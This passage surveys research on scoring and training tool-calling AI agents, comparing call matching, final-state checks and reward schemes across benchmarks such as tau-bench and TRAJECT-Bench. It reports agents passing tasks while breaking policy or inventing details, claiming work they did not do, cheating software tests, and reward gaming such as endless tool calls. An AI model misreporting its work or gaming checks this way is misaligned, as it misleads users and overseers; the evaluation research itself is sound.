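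In another experiment, the researchers chose maths problems that a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had failed in all 16 attempts. They trained one copy of the smaller model with a limit of 4,000 tokens per run, too few to finish any problem, and another with 8,000. When both later had 16,000 tokens, the copy trained with 4,000 did better. The copy trained with 8,000 had begun to guess the answer early and stop. Fu and colleagues suspect that it was trying to finish within its limit, whereas the 4,000-token copy could earn reward only from intermediate points. If they are right, training a model on a goal it can barely reach can lead to worse habits than training it on one it can't reach at all.

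Partial credit can break the ties in GRPO, but when every run fails, dividing by the standard deviation gives the milestones full weight in the update, however small their reward. Suppose seven of eight failed runs score 0 and the eighth gets 0.05 for one milestone. Its advantage is about 2.65, the same as if it had passed with a score of 1.

One possible compromise is to give 1 for a correct final state and keep the total partial credit very small, perhaps no more than 0.1. In groups with a success, the pass then outweighs everything else, and the shortcut scores higher than the run that never finishes. The agent would again have little to lose by gambling, so harmful actions would need a separate penalty that puts a run's score below the score for stopping. On tasks the agent never completes, a badly chosen milestone would do as much damage as before.

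## Studies that score the same runs in more than one way

Several groups have scored the same recorded runs in two or more ways, which shows how much the results differ between criteria. In most of these studies, a language model produces at least one of the scores, so some of the difference may come from the model's scoring errors.

### The right tools and the right answer

He, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared call matching with a check on the agent's final answer. Their benchmark, *TRAJECT-Bench*, has 5,670 queries and 1,228 tools from real web services for travel, finance, music and other domains. They removed tools with duplicate functions, so a query should usually have only one right set of tools. In parallel queries the calls are independent, and the reference is an unordered set. In sequential queries each call needs the output of an earlier one. Every parallel query has a simple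 version that spells out the request and a hard version that only hints at it, for example by asking for "hotels with good record" instead of hotels sorted by review score.

Exact match here means that the agent used the same tools as the reference, whatever arguments it gave them. Inclusion is recall, the share of the reference tools that the agent used. A language model judged whether the final answer matched the recorded one. The table averages the published results for ten models, including Claude-4, Gemini-2.5-pro and DeepSeek-V3.1.

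| Queries | Exact match | Inclusion | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, simple | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Parallel, hard | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Sequential | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

For some models, the gap between the two scores is larger than average. On hard queries, GPT5-mini matched the reference tools in 15.5% of runs but answered correctly in 38.0%. So at least 22.5% of its runs, more than half of the correct ones, reached the right answer with a different set of tools. Gemini-2.5-flash matched the tools more often (21.6%) but answered correctly less often (26.3%), so the two scores rank these models in opposite orders.

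Some of those 22.5% are surely good runs that call matching rejects. He and colleagues describe an agent that was asked about the airport in Zurich and also fetched a list of every airport code in the world, which was wasteful but harmless. Other runs may resemble run G, in which the agent guessed Dana's number. He and colleagues also point out that models can sometimes answer from memory after calling the wrong tools. The two scores can't distinguish a lucky or remembered answer from one reached by a legitimate alternative route, so an unknown share of the 22.5% are call matching's mistakes.

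On sequential queries the two averages are nearly equal, but the scores may still differ on many individual runs. Claude-4 scored 81.9% on exact match and 81.3% on answers, so its two scores could differ on anywhere from under 1% to 37% of its runs. Six of the ten models scored lower on answers than on exact match, so each must have had runs in which it called the right tools but gave a wrong answer. This isn't surprising when exact match ignores arguments, since an agent can call the right hotel search with the wrong city. Researchers could remove the uncertainty by publishing how many runs passed both tests, only one, or neither.

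### Passes that hide a violation

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, did count individual runs. They looked for runs that pass τ-bench although the agent broke a rule or misled the customer, which they call corrupt successes. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each attempted every airline and retail task four times. A GPT-5 judge then read the company's policy, the task's reference information and the full transcript, and checked six things:

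- the agent's actions followed the policy
- what it told the customer about the policy was true
- it reported the data from its tools accurately
- it had actually done what it claimed to have done
- it respected the customer's stated wishes
- it answered the customer's questions or explained why it couldn't

A run passes the stricter test only if it passes τ-bench and all six checks.

| Model | Domain | Passes τ-bench | Also passes all six checks | Share of passes with a violation |
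|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In retail, Mistral ranks above Kimi on τ-bench's own score but below it on the stricter one. The two scores differ even more if an agent has to pass a task in all four attempts. GPT-5 did so on 58% of retail tasks by τ-bench's score but on only 24% with the six checks, which was the best result of any model in either domain.

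Cao and colleagues read all 131 flagged airline passes themselves (32 from GPT-5, 36 from Kimi and 63 from Mistral, with the percentages implying 200 runs per model). They agreed with the judge on 94% to 95% of them. In one typical false alarm, the agent said "forfeited" instead of the policy's term, "non-refundable". This is good evidence that most of the flagged violations are real. It doesn't show how many violations the judge missed in the runs it cleared, so the true share of passes with violations could be higher.

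Under the stricter test, any violation disqualifies a run, so a slightly wrong account of a baggage rule counts the same as a refund issued without authority. The headline range of 27% to 78% therefore doesn't measure the share of customers who were harmed. Cao and colleagues themselves suggest weighting violations by risk.

Call matching would also miss many of these violations, so the results are not an argument for it. False statements about policy or data made up 35% of GPT-5's violations in the airline domain, 55% of Mistral's and 65% of Kimi's. Mistral, for example, got refund sums wrong and invented flight details. Call matching doesn't examine the agent's messages, so it would miss these errors, as a final-state check does. Actions that broke the policy accounted for 24% to 35% of violations. Call matching might catch some of these, such as a skipped lookup, but not a failure to ask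 for confirmation.

The manual review also found faults in the benchmark. Some task definitions omit a legitimate way of handling the request. When the agent handles it that way, the run passes a natural-language assertion but fails the database comparison because a record has changed. In other runs, the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to carry it out. Some of these runs passed by accident.

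A final-state check is better at catching the opposite problem, in which the agent tells the customer the job is done but the database shows it isn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this false success and uses τ²-bench to study it, because the benchmark's completion labels don't depend on what the agent says. No run can be both a corrupt success and a false success, because the benchmark passes corrupt successes and fails false ones. Run E becomes a false success if the agent adds "I've let Dana know". A judge that reads only the transcript might accept the claim, especially if it is a language model that accepts confident closing messages without checking them.

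### How much of a run is unnecessary

Redundant calls can make up much of a run, and a check on the result ignores them. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined 221 runs by Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take web searches, calculations and file reading to answer. GAIA scores only the answer, which must match the recorded one exactly after some normalization. A third model, Qwen3.8-27B, labelled each call removable if the agent could have left it out or merged it with a neighbouring call.

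By this measure, 183 of the 221 runs (83%) contained at least one removable call, and 68% of all calls were removable. The larger model did only slightly better than the smaller one, with removable calls in 80% of its runs compared with 86%. Ye and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards correct answers without penalizing calls.

They sorted the waste into three kinds. The table gives the share of the 183 affected runs that had each kind, and one run can have several.

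| Kind of waste | Share of affected runs | Wrong answers in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that add no new relevant information | 91% | 42% |
| Near-copies of an earlier call | 63% | 68% |
| Searches made while ignoring a useful clue already found | 42% | 74% |

Of the 166 runs with calls that added nothing, about 96 still ended in a correct answer, so at least 43% of the 221 runs received full marks on GAIA despite containing such a call. In one run outside this sample, the 27B model found the page it needed with its first two calls, then made 13 more before giving the right answer. Seven of the 13 repeated a search for the same clinical trial.

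Runs with repeated calls failed more often, but this doesn't show that repetition causes failure. Hard questions probably lead an agent both to repeat calls and to fail.

The 68% figure depends on one judge model and on hindsight. A search that turns up nothing is easy to label as removable once the answer is known, but the agent could not have known that beforehand. The failed send in run D might get the same label, although it was useful to the agent. The label also covers what Ye and colleagues call over-verification, in which the agent keeps confirming a fact it has already established. Some users would want at least one such check before relying on the answer.

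Ye and colleagues found some support for the judge's labels by comparing them with a fixed rule on a later set of 7,964 calls. The rule flags a call if it uses the same tool as an earlier call, with nearly the same arguments and result. It flagged 1,307 calls, and the judge had labelled 99.8% of these as removable. But near-copies are the easiest kind of waste to recognise, and they made up only 16% of the calls. No comparable test checks the judge's decisions that a new search was unnecessary.

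Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, found far less waste with a different method, TRACE, which doesn't need a reference solution. As the agent works, TRACE stores each call with its arguments and result in an "evidence bank". If the agent's answer is correct, a language model then picks out the smallest part of the bank that is enough to derive it. Efficiency is the size of that part divided by the size of the whole bank, so an agent that made five calls and needed four has an efficiency of 0.8.

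Nine models attempted GTA, a benchmark of questions about images and other files, and four models served as judges. Claude-Sonnet-4, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini each had an average efficiency of 0.93 or 0.94, meaning about 6% or 7% of what they collected was unnecessary, a tenth of the proportion in the GAIA runs. The two studies used different tasks, agents and judges, and Kim and colleagues measured efficiency only in successful runs, so neither number is a general rate of redundancy. TRACE also counts waste only among the calls the agent made, so an agent that needed every step of a long route has an efficiency of 1 even if a shorter route existed.

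### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

One of TRACE's two other scores is for hallucination. An agent gets a lower score if its written reasoning at any step relies on information that isn't in the evidence bank. This would probably catch the guess in run G if the agent wrote down the number before sending. The definition of hallucination is meant to include correct knowledge from the model's own memory, so an agent would also be penalized for relying on its memory of where the Golden Gate Bridge is.

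Kim and colleagues measured adaptivity by adding fake tools with names similar to the real ones. An agent that calls a fake tool gets an error message, and the judge decides whether its next step is a sensible alternative. Run D shows this kind of recovery.

A developer who chose between models on accuracy alone could miss differences on other measures. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini had almost the same accuracy, at 52.8% and 52.6%. Averaged over the judges, GPT-4.1 recovered from 81% of failed calls and o3-mini from 63%, but o3-mini had a slightly better hallucination score, with 99% of its steps grounded in evidence compared with 98% for GPT-4.1. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-7B were also close on accuracy, at 37% and 39%, but Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.78 on efficiency and Qwen-7B scored 0.90.

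Some of the differences are smaller than the disagreement between judges. Llama-3.1-8B's efficiency score was 0.46 with o3-mini as the judge and 0.74 with GPT-4.1. Kim and colleagues had tested the judges beforehand by inserting unnecessary steps into runs, and Claude-Sonnet-4 labelled 95% of the steps correctly. The unnecessary calls that real agents make are usually somewhat related to the task, so they are probably harder to classify than the inserted steps.

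The same test is one of the few direct measurements of how a scoring method treats order. Kim and colleagues scored several correct, efficient runs of the same task that differed only in the order of their calls. An ideal method would give every run 100. With Claude-Sonnet-4 as the judge, TRACE averaged 98.7 (standard deviation 1.3). PIPA, an earlier method that checks whether each step is consistent with the state before it, averaged 77.3 (standard deviation 10.0). PIPA marked agents down when they had to handle several input files in parallel, although the order made no difference to the user. A method can therefore penalize harmless reordering even without a reference sequence to compare with.

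### Scoring against a set of allowed paths

*CORE*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, is a compromise between comparing runs with one reference and using no reference. It represents a task as a deterministic finite automaton, a diagram of states in which each call leads from the current state to exactly one next state. A run is valid if its calls lead from the starting state to an accepting one. The automaton is closely related to a reward machine, but it defines acceptable paths instead of assigning rewards.

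An automaton for Dana's text could use four states to record whether the agent has looked her up and whether the service is on, and a fifth for a text delivered once both are true. Trying to send while the service is off leaves the state unchanged. Sending after both preparations leads to the fifth state, the accepting state, and sending again from there leads to a failure state. This automaton accepts runs A, B, C and D and rejects E and F. It can distinguish D from F without reading the tools' replies because it tracks whether the service was on when the agent tried to send. Run G fails if the automaton's author makes texting without a lookup lead to the failure state too. The author also has to decide how to treat the Wi-Fi changes in run H.

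The framework scores a run on five measures, including path correctness, the rate of harmful calls and efficiency. One of the five combines path correctness with Kendall's tau, a standard measure of how closely two orderings agree. According to the paper, the measures revealed important differences between agents that a final-state check would have treated as equivalent. Whoever writes the automaton has to think of every acceptable path, as with a list of reference paths.

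In *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafts several plans for a task, and the program keeps a milestone if it appears in more than half of the valid plans. This saves the labour that ToolSandbox's graphs require. It doesn't entirely remove the bias towards one route, because a majority vote can turn the most popular route into a requirement. If four of five valid plans search the contacts for Dana's number, an agent that finds it in an old message would presumably miss a milestone.

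Shi and colleagues scored each run both as a whole and stage by stage between milestones. The runs came from four models on ToolSandbox and on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs. On ToolSandbox, the stage-by-stage scores were 5 to 9 points lower than the whole-run scores. On SWE-bench Pro, the ranking of the models changed.

| Model on SWE-bench Pro | Judged as a whole | Judged in stages |
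|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.5 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.1 | 64.9 |
| Qwen-Plus | 64.0 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 63.6 | 69.9 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro moved from last place to second, but its overall score had a standard deviation of 8.9 points, so its last place may have been due to chance. Shi and colleagues count the wider spread between models, 85% wider on ToolSandbox, as an advantage of their method. A wider spread is useful only if the new differences are real, and the scores alone can't establish this. The method also stops runs it classifies as hopeless (between 17% and 27% of those on ToolSandbox), so part of the change may come from agents losing the chance to recover. Qwen3-Max was both the judge and one of the four agents.

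### Whether to judge the path at all

Software tasks provide the most extreme example of a result that depends on how evaluators treat the agent's path. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half of the time. Its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, puts the horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and at over 270 hours if it counts as success. A run that cheats can pass the automatic test without doing the work the test was meant to measure, so an evaluator has to check how the agent got its result to know which figure applies.

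The ratio of about 24 overstates how often the two ways of counting disagreed. The horizon is the task length at which the estimated success rate crosses 50%, and reclassifying a modest number of runs on the longest tasks can change it greatly. METR had also said in May that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The larger figure is best read as a sign that the measurement becomes unreliable when cheating counts as success.

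In *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), Anthropic nevertheless advises developers that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took. It says that checking for a particular sequence of tool calls makes tests too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers hadn't thought of.

*GroundEval* (2026) argues nearly the opposite for agents that work on stored data, on the grounds that "the evidence path is part of the answer". The framework treats a true answer as invalid if the agent couldn't have reached it with the information and permissions it had at the time. Run G is a simple example, since the agent texted the right number without ever having access to it. Cao and colleagues come to a similar conclusion from their customer-service runs and want evaluators to reject any success that involves a violation.

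These positions conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic objects to requiring one sequence of steps, and the results from *TRAJECT-Bench* and TRACE suggest that it is right. Cao and colleagues propose checking rules that apply whatever steps the agent takes, such as not inventing a confirmation number. An evaluator can let the agent choose its own steps, check the result, and still fail a run that broke one of these rules. Deciding who checks the rules is harder, since those about what the agent told the customer usually need a person or a language model as judge.

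Re-scoring recorded runs can't show how an agent trained on either score would behave. Training an agent with τ-bench's score plus the six checks as the reward might make it describe policies more accurately, or it might teach the agent to avoid mentioning a policy unless the customer asks, because it can't misstate a policy it never mentions. The effect of penalizing tool calls is just as uncertain, since the agent could drop its repeated searches or the one check that would have caught a mistake.

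## Training experiments that reward matching calls

Reference calls are a convenient basis for a reward because public datasets already record the correct calls for tens of thousands of user requests, so a short program can score each attempt. In 2025, the ToolRL project used such data to give credit for every correct part of a call, while the Tool-N1 project used it to give credit only if the whole call was correct.

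### Partial credit or all or nothing

*ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train four small models on 4,000 examples: Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2 with 3 billion. It split multi-step runs into single steps. At each step, the model reads a recorded conversation, including the results of earlier calls, and writes only the next call or set of calls. It never has to respond to the result of its own call.

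A reply earns 1 point for the right format, plus a correctness reward between −3 and 3:

*R* = 6 × (*r*ₙ + *r*ₚ + *r*ᵥ) / *S* − 3

Here *r*ₙ is the number of tool names that appear in both the agent's calls and the reference, divided by the number of different names across both. For each reference call, *r*ₚ adds the same ratio for parameter names, and *r*ᵥ adds a point for each parameter value that matches. *S* is the highest possible total. If the reference step is the text to Dana, with a number and a message as parameters, *S* is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. A call with the right message but the wrong number gets 3 of the 4 points, which gives a correctness reward of 1.5.

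Tool-N1, from Zhang and colleagues at Nvidia, would give that call no reward. Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN write in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) that Tool-N1 also uses GRPO but gives a reward of 1 only if the reasoning has a valid format and the call is correct.

Both projects claimed to beat supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce recorded answers. Tool-N1's 7- and 14-billion-parameter models outperformed several fine-tuned models on API-Bank and the Berkeley leaderboard. Qian and colleagues reported a 17% improvement over untrained models and 15% over fine-tuned ones. On the Berkeley leaderboard, their training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 42.0% to 58.4%, while a copy fine-tuned on the same 4,000 examples scored 36.5%.

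Qian and colleagues also tried stricter versions of their own reward. The strictest gives credit for correctness only if the whole set of calls matches. With it, the overall leaderboard score was 36.7% instead of 46.2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 36.0% instead of 44.1% for Llama, and 51.4% instead of 53.0% for Qwen2.5-3B. They conclude that detailed credit gives a richer training signal. However, much of Qwen2.5-1.5B's lower score came from failing to recognise when no available tool suited the request. It recognised this 82.5% of the time before training, 56.4% after training with detailed credit, and 12.2% after training with the strict reward. Its accuracy on one of the leaderboard's basic sets of AST tests was similar under the two rewards (76.4% with the strict reward and 78.0% with detailed credit).

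In *MATCH*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on ToolRL's data with each kind of reward. Partial credit scored 3.8 points higher on both benchmarks, with 64.3% against 60.5% on API-Bank and 57.7% against 53.9% on the Berkeley leaderboard. The experiment tested Tool-N1's reward, not the original models.

### Matching calls or imitating them

It is less clear that either reward beats plain imitation. Laskar and colleagues trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on three datasets and a mixture of them. Their reward gives up to 0.2 for format, 0.3 for tool names and 0.5 for arguments, and deducts 0.1 for each call beyond the number in the reference. Imitation was best in 15 of the 18 settings where the test and training examples came from the same dataset.

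GRPO did better in the transfer tests. It was best in 29 of 54 settings, though its average lead over imitation was less than one point. But 18 of the 54 settings used the mixture, which includes examples from the test's own dataset. GRPO was clearly first in 25 of the other 36, based on the published scores.

The average lead is small, but some individual differences are very large. After training on the Glaive dataset, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 72.8% on another dataset, xLAM, with GRPO and only 43.5% with imitation. After training on ToolACE, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 41.4% on xLAM with GRPO and 75.5% with imitation, compared with 76.6% before any training. GRPO also caused large drops at 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, but not at the three other sizes. Developers who use GRPO therefore have reason to test the trained agent on unfamiliar tools.

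The results of imitation also depend on how the model is trained. Laskar and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. When they fine-tuned all the parameters of the 4-billion-parameter model, it scored lower than with LoRA on all three datasets, and on two of them it scored lower than before fine-tuning. In the ToolRL experiments, imitation also made Qwen2.5-7B worse, so ToolRL's lead over imitation may be partly due to a weak baseline.

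Laskar and colleagues used the same program to compute the reward and to measure success, which they defined as the share of examples in which the model reproduced every reference call. Their results show how well each method teaches a model to match those calls, but not whether the agent would complete a user's task.

### Arguments attached to the wrong tool

Liu and colleagues object to ToolRL's reward because it gives credit for arguments even when the agent chooses the wrong tool. Suppose the phone also had a tool that saves a draft, with the same two parameters as `send_message`. An agent that saves the right text to the right number as a draft gets 3 of ToolRL's 4 points, the same as one that sends the text to the wrong number, and Dana doesn't receive the message in either case.

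MATCH makes each part of the credit depend on the part before it. A call to the right tool earns 0.4. It earns another 0.3 if all its parameter names match, and a final 0.3 if all the values match too. The draft gets 0, and the text to the wrong number gets 0.7.

Liu and colleagues claim that a call's arguments have no meaning without the right tool. That is true when the call is executed, but perhaps not when an agent is learning, since an agent that found the right number has learned something useful even if it then picks the wrong tool. Experiments are needed to show which matters more, and theirs favour MATCH. Training on all the data with MATCH's reward gave 66.7% on API-Bank, against 64.3% with ToolRL's, and 59.6% against 57.7% on the Berkeley leaderboard. MATCH also has a curriculum that selects examples near the limit of the model's current ability. With this curriculum, the scores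 were 72.2% against 65.3% on API-Bank and 62.9% against 60.1% on the Berkeley leaderboard.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the gate, because MATCH's reward also requires every value in a call to match before it gives any credit for values, and it deducts nothing for unnecessary calls. A test of the same reward without the gate would show how much the gate contributes. The gains on API-Bank are concentrated in the hardest of its three levels. The published percentages imply that the full method answered 47 more questions correctly than ToolRL, including 36 more at that level, which has 131 questions.

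### What single steps can teach

ToolRL and MATCH both ignore the order of calls within a step, so an agent can request the lookup and the change of setting in either order in one message. But across steps, training on recorded conversations favours the reference's order. The reference for Dana's task starts with the lookup, so an agent that starts by switching on the service, as in run B, gets ToolRL's lowest correctness reward even though its first move is good. The first attempt to send the text in run D gets the same reward.

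Because each example ends with the agent's call, the agent can't practise recovering from its own errors. It can learn recovery only from recorded conversations in which an earlier call failed. Training also does little to discourage redundant calls. ToolRL's formula, as written, deducts nothing for sending the same text to Dana twice in one step, because it counts each tool name only once.

The agent learns even less from these rewards about what to tell the user. ToolRL checks that a reply is present where the reference has one, but doesn't check the reply's content. MATCH leaves examples with a direct reply out of the reinforcement learning. In *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning*, Paprunia, Kharidia and Doshi (2025) went further and gave zero reward to any output with text outside the call. Their models had tended to introduce a correct call with a phrase such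 as "This is the correct tool call", which a program that accepts only the call can't process. The penalty helped raise Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 6.1% to 71.1%. This penalty suits a model that only writes calls for other software, but an agent trained this way would need separate training to talk to people.

### When extra calls cost nothing

In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on whole runs with working chemistry tools. A typical question asks for a compound's identifier in a public database and then for its molecular weight, which the agent can look up only with the identifier. The reference solutions have two to six calls, 3.15 on average. The researchers trained on 1,566 questions and tested on 200.

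To compare rewards, they trained Qwen2.5-7B for 100 steps without imitation training beforehand. One reward was recall, the share of reference calls that the agent made with the right arguments. Of three others that used F1, one compared only tool names, another compared names and arguments, and the third averaged an F1 for names with a score for reporting the tools' results in the answer. In the table, a repeat is a call to a tool the agent has already used in the run, and the last column is an F1 that gives credit for each correct parameter value.

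| Reward | Calls per question | Repeats | Runs with no answer | Parameter F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, names and arguments | 18.33 | 49.6% | 97.0% | 27.2 |
| F1, names only | 3.13 | 0.6% | 0% | 83.2 |
| F1, names and arguments | 3.06 | 1.1% | 0% | 84.3 |
| F1 for names, plus results in the answer | 3.16 | 3.9% | 0% | 82.7 |

The agent trained on recall called 98% of the tools in the reference solutions, more than any other agent. But it kept calling tools until it reached the limit, so in 97% of runs the user got no answer. A recall reward makes this behaviour optimal. The paper gives the limit as 16 calls, but the agent averaged 18.33, presumably because it sometimes made several calls in one turn.

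Including precision was enough to prevent this. All three F1 rewards brought the number of calls to within 0.1 of the reference average, and every run ended with an answer. F1 also corrected an agent that already made too many calls. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B had a precision of 36.7% and a recall of 84.9%, which implies about seven calls per question. After training with F1 for names and arguments as the reward, its precision was 95.3% and its recall 93.6%.

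The result seems to hold outside chemistry too. *ASTRA* (2026) describes the same comparison with rewards based on how many of a job's required sub-tasks the agent solved. Rewarding recall alone made runs steadily longer until training collapsed. Rewarding precision, the number of solved sub-tasks divided by the number of calls, made runs much shorter, and rewarding F1 avoided both extremes. Paprunia and colleagues also found that without a strict penalty, their models hedged by adding calls.

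A model can keep calling tools after it stops being rewarded for doing so. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for tool calls in the first stage of training and only for correct answers in the second. It still made three to five calls per question in the second stage, whereas a model rewarded only for correct answers throughout training made about one. Rewarding every tool call in the first stage, useful or not, also produced many redundant calls.

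### Repairing calls and answering the question

Dariani and colleagues report that their agents correct failed calls. In one run, the agent had to convert a compound's database number into a chemical formula and then calculate two properties from the formula. It misspelt a parameter name, read the error message and repeated the call with the right name. The researchers conclude that the agent can't have learned this by imitating the reference solutions, because those contain only successful calls.

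F1 rewards such a repair. The failed call counts as unnecessary, so the run scores 0.86 instead of 1, but an agent that gave up after the error would score 0. Under exact matching, both runs would score 0. Training may not have produced the behaviour, because the model may already have been able to correct a misspelt name. The paper gives one example and doesn't report how often the model made such repairs before or after training.

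The F1 reward for names and arguments doesn't depend on the final answer. The chemistry results in the next table show how this can affect accuracy, measured as the share of the agent's answers to the 200 test questions that GPT-4o-mini judged correct.

| Model | Untrained | Imitation only | F1 reward only | Imitation, then F1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0% | 65.5% | 60.0% | 68.5% |
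| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.0% | 65.5% | 57.0% | 68.0% |

The reward improved the answers of all three untrained models, presumably because an agent with the right results has more to report. But when applied after imitation training, it lowered Llama's answer score from 69.5% to 64.0%, while the model's F1 for tool names rose from 94.8 to 95.9. Dariani and colleagues point out that imitation trains the model on complete answers, whereas the reward does not score them.

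Rewarding the answer as well didn't solve the problem. The third F1 reward gave credit only if the agent repeated the tools' results exactly. The answers included 92% of the numerical results to within 1%, but only 57% exactly. The reward therefore penalized many agents for rounding, and training with it was the least stable of the four. An obvious next step would be to allow a small tolerance.

### A budget for extra calls

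F1 penalizes every call outside the reference, including sensible checks. In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) present PROVE, an IBM method that allows some extra calls before imposing a penalty. They built 20 simulated services with 343 tools, including a bank, a calendar and a shop, and trained agents on whole conversations in which the calls change the services' data.

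The main term for matching is coverage:

coverage = (1/*n*) Σ *m*(*g*) × *o*(*g*)

The sum runs over the *n* steps of the reference. *m*(*g*) is 1 if the agent made a call that matches step *g*, and *o*(*g*) is 1 if that call came after all the steps it depends on. Independent steps can come in any order, as in a milestone graph. A call matches a step if it has the same tool name and parameter names, even if the parameter values differ.

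The budget for a reference of *n* calls is *n* plus half of *n*, rounded up, so an agent can make 6 calls in a 4-call task before any penalty applies. If it makes *c* calls and the budget is *B*, the efficiency term is

−0.5 × max(0, *c* − *B*) / *B*

The total reward is a weighted sum of five terms. Coverage and validity each have a weight of 0.5. Validity checks that each call is well formed and runs without an error. The share of calls whose tool is in the reference has a weight of 0.2, efficiency 0.15, and matching argument values 0.1. A perfect run scores 1.3.

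The penalty is mild. In a 4-call task, the first call over the budget lowers the reward by 0.0125, while completing another step adds 0.125 for coverage. Ignoring the other terms, the call is worth making if it has more than a 10% chance of completing a step. Under F1, that chance must be much higher when a run is going well.

The next table applies the formula to the runs from the worked task, where the budget is 5 calls.

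| Run | PROVE reward |
|---|---|
| A: as in the reference | 1.30 |
| B: setting before lookup | 1.30 |
| C: repeated lookup | 1.30 |
| D: failed send, then recovery | 1.26 or 1.09 |
| E: never sends | 1.13 |
| F: sends twice | 1.30 |
| G: guessed number | 0.97 |
| H: Wi-Fi off and on | 1.22 |

PROVE gives full marks to runs that reorder calls or repeat a lookup, and it scores the guess in run G lowest. But it gives full marks to the duplicate text in run F too, because the budget treats a second message the same as a harmless lookup. Run D scores less than F because one of its calls failed. D would score below E, which never sends the text, if the program matched the reference's send to D's failed attempt, but the paper doesn't specify how the program chooses between two matching calls. Sending the text to the wrong number would lower the score by less than 0.02, since the term for argument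 values has a small weight and is averaged over all three calls.

GRPO can magnify even a small loss, but a group containing only runs like A and F would not train the agent to stop sending duplicates.

Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B with parts of the reward removed. Both benchmarks in the table mainly check the state the agent leaves behind.

| Reward for Qwen3-4B | Berkeley multi-turn | τ²-bench |
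|---|---|---|
| No training | 18.8 | 25.0 |
| Full reward | 29.0 | 28.6 |
| Without coverage | 26.6 | 29.0 |
| Without validity | 23.8 | 30.7 |
| Without tool names | 23.0 | 27.8 |
| Without argument values | 30.6 | 24.5 |
| Without the penalty for extra calls | 25.0 | 28.5 |
| With a penalty from the first extra call | 22.4 | 25.5 |

Penalizing the first extra call gave worse results than no penalty. This fits the researchers' view that some tasks need exploratory calls that the reference lacks. Removing coverage, the reward term for completing the reference calls in the right order, made no real difference on τ²-bench. Removing the small reward term for argument values did affect results, perhaps because a database comparison fails if the agent changes the wrong customer order or uses the wrong payment method.

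These differences may partly be chance. When Abdelaziz and colleagues generated the training data with another model, the Berkeley score fell from 29.0 to 22.6, almost as large as the largest drop in the table, but they describe the results from the two datasets as within noise. If so, most of the Berkeley differences in the table could be noise too, and ranking the components would require repeated training runs.

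### Whether matching carries over to final states

Training on single steps helped some agents in longer tasks. Qian and colleagues report that ToolRL raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn conversations from 4.3% to 18.1%, but their three smaller models stayed below 4%. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the 7B model scored 10.0% with the all-or-nothing reward, 11.3% with ToolRL's reward and 22.6% with the full MATCH method. The two papers' ToolRL scores differ by almost seven points, so the 1.3-point gap between partial credit and all or nothing is weak evidence that partial credit works better. MATCH's larger lead is more convincing, but its reward accounts for only part of it, since MATCH scored 15.4% without the curriculum.

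ToolRL's agents also improved at answering questions with a web search tool, although training had not rewarded correct answers. Qwen2.5-3B went from 52% to 60% correct while making fewer searches, 1.3 per question instead of 1.8. Qwen2.5-7B went from 69.6% to 72.0% with slightly more searches. The test seems to have 125 questions, so the 7B model's gain would be three more correct answers.

PROVE provides the best evidence of transfer because Abdelaziz and colleagues tested four models on τ²-bench and compared training with the reward to training by imitation on the same data.

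| Model | Berkeley: untrained | Imitation | PROVE | τ²-bench: untrained | Imitation | PROVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.8 | 26.2 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 19.6 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 | 22.4 | 26.9 | 25.8 | 11.5 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1 | 22.5 | 16.8 | 15.0 | 15.2 | 21.8 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 33.4 | 29.0 | 33.5 | 24.9 | 19.6 | 31.3 |

On τ²-bench, PROVE improved all four models by 3.5 to 6.8 points, whereas imitation made three of them worse. The reward used reference calls and the success of each call but did not compare the final database with a target, so some of what an agent learns by matching calls helps it reach the right state. The gains on the Berkeley conversations were less consistent, and two models hardly improved.

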